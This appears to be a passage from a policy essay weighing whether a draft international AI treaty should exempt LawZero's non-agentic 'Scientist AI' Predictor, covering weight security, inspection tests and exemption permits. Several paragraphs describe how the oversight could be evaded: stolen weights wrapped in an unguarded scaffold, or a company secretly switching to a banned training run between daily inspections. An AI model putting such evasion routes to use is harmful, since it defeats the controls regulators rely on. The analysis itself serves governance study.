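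**Security of the weights.** Anyone who copied the Predictor's weights (its learned parameters) could write a scaffold with no guardrail. A trillion parameters at one byte each would fit on a portable drive. The treaty draft forbids inspectors from removing data from the facility, but it requires developers to give the international technical body copies of the model on request, and each copy would also need protection.

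Inspectors could also test the training process in a small artificial world, such as the counter that moves left or right. They might train 100 small Predictors and record which way each one leans when the counter is at zero. A neutral process should produce about 50 of each. If 70 leaned right, the process would almost certainly be biased. An even split would be weak evidence that a large Predictor is unbiased, because it could have preferences about things that no small world includes.

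Inspection also raises a political problem. Canada and Germany are funding LawZero partly to gain technological independence, and they might not accept American or Chinese inspectors being able to stop its training runs.

### Whether to exempt such systems

The argument for exempting Scientist AI is that it could serve the purpose of the bans. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the treaty draft describes the danger as superhuman AI built with "present methods". Scientist AI is an attempt to find a different method, and its designers want it to help with the alignment research that would eventually allow governments to lift the restrictions. Banning this work might make the restrictions last longer.

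The draft allows exceptions to the training limits for safety evaluations, and officials could presume approval for runs below 10²⁴ operations. A guardrail that checks an agent's actions is arguably a continuous safety evaluation, but a general research adviser fits that category less well.

The case against an exemption is also strong. Bengio and colleagues point out that people could recover an ordinary language model from an accurate Predictor. Exempting a Predictor as capable as the best models would therefore also exempt a language model of similar ability, which its owner could use as the basis for an agent.

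Other developers would want the same exemption. A company could describe its next model as non-agentic, and inspectors could not disprove this from the model's answers. The company would also have a legal reason to keep many chips running. By the draft's figures, 100,000 H100s can perform 10²⁴ operations in less than three hours, so the company could secretly switch to another training run and break the ban before the next day's inspection.

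Even an honest developer might want to go further than its exemption allowed. For example, LawZero is now researching agents, which a permit for a system that only answers questions would not cover. To build them, LawZero would only need to write new code around the Predictor it had already trained.

These objections rule out exempting every system that its developer calls non-agentic. They are weaker against a permit for one Predictor at one facility, where inspectors are always present and the weights never leave the building. The permit could require the operator to keep complete query logs and to apply again before connecting the Predictor to an agent or using its scores to train another model. The permit would still depend on good security, because anyone who stole the weights could ignore all of these conditions.

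LawZero could begin within the 10²⁴ limit and would need permission only to use its new methods. If training methods have kept improving at the same rate since mid-2025, a run of that size now produces a model about as good as DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B. A Predictor on that scale would be large enough to test contextualization, calibration and the effect of more computation. Officials could demand the results before considering a larger run.
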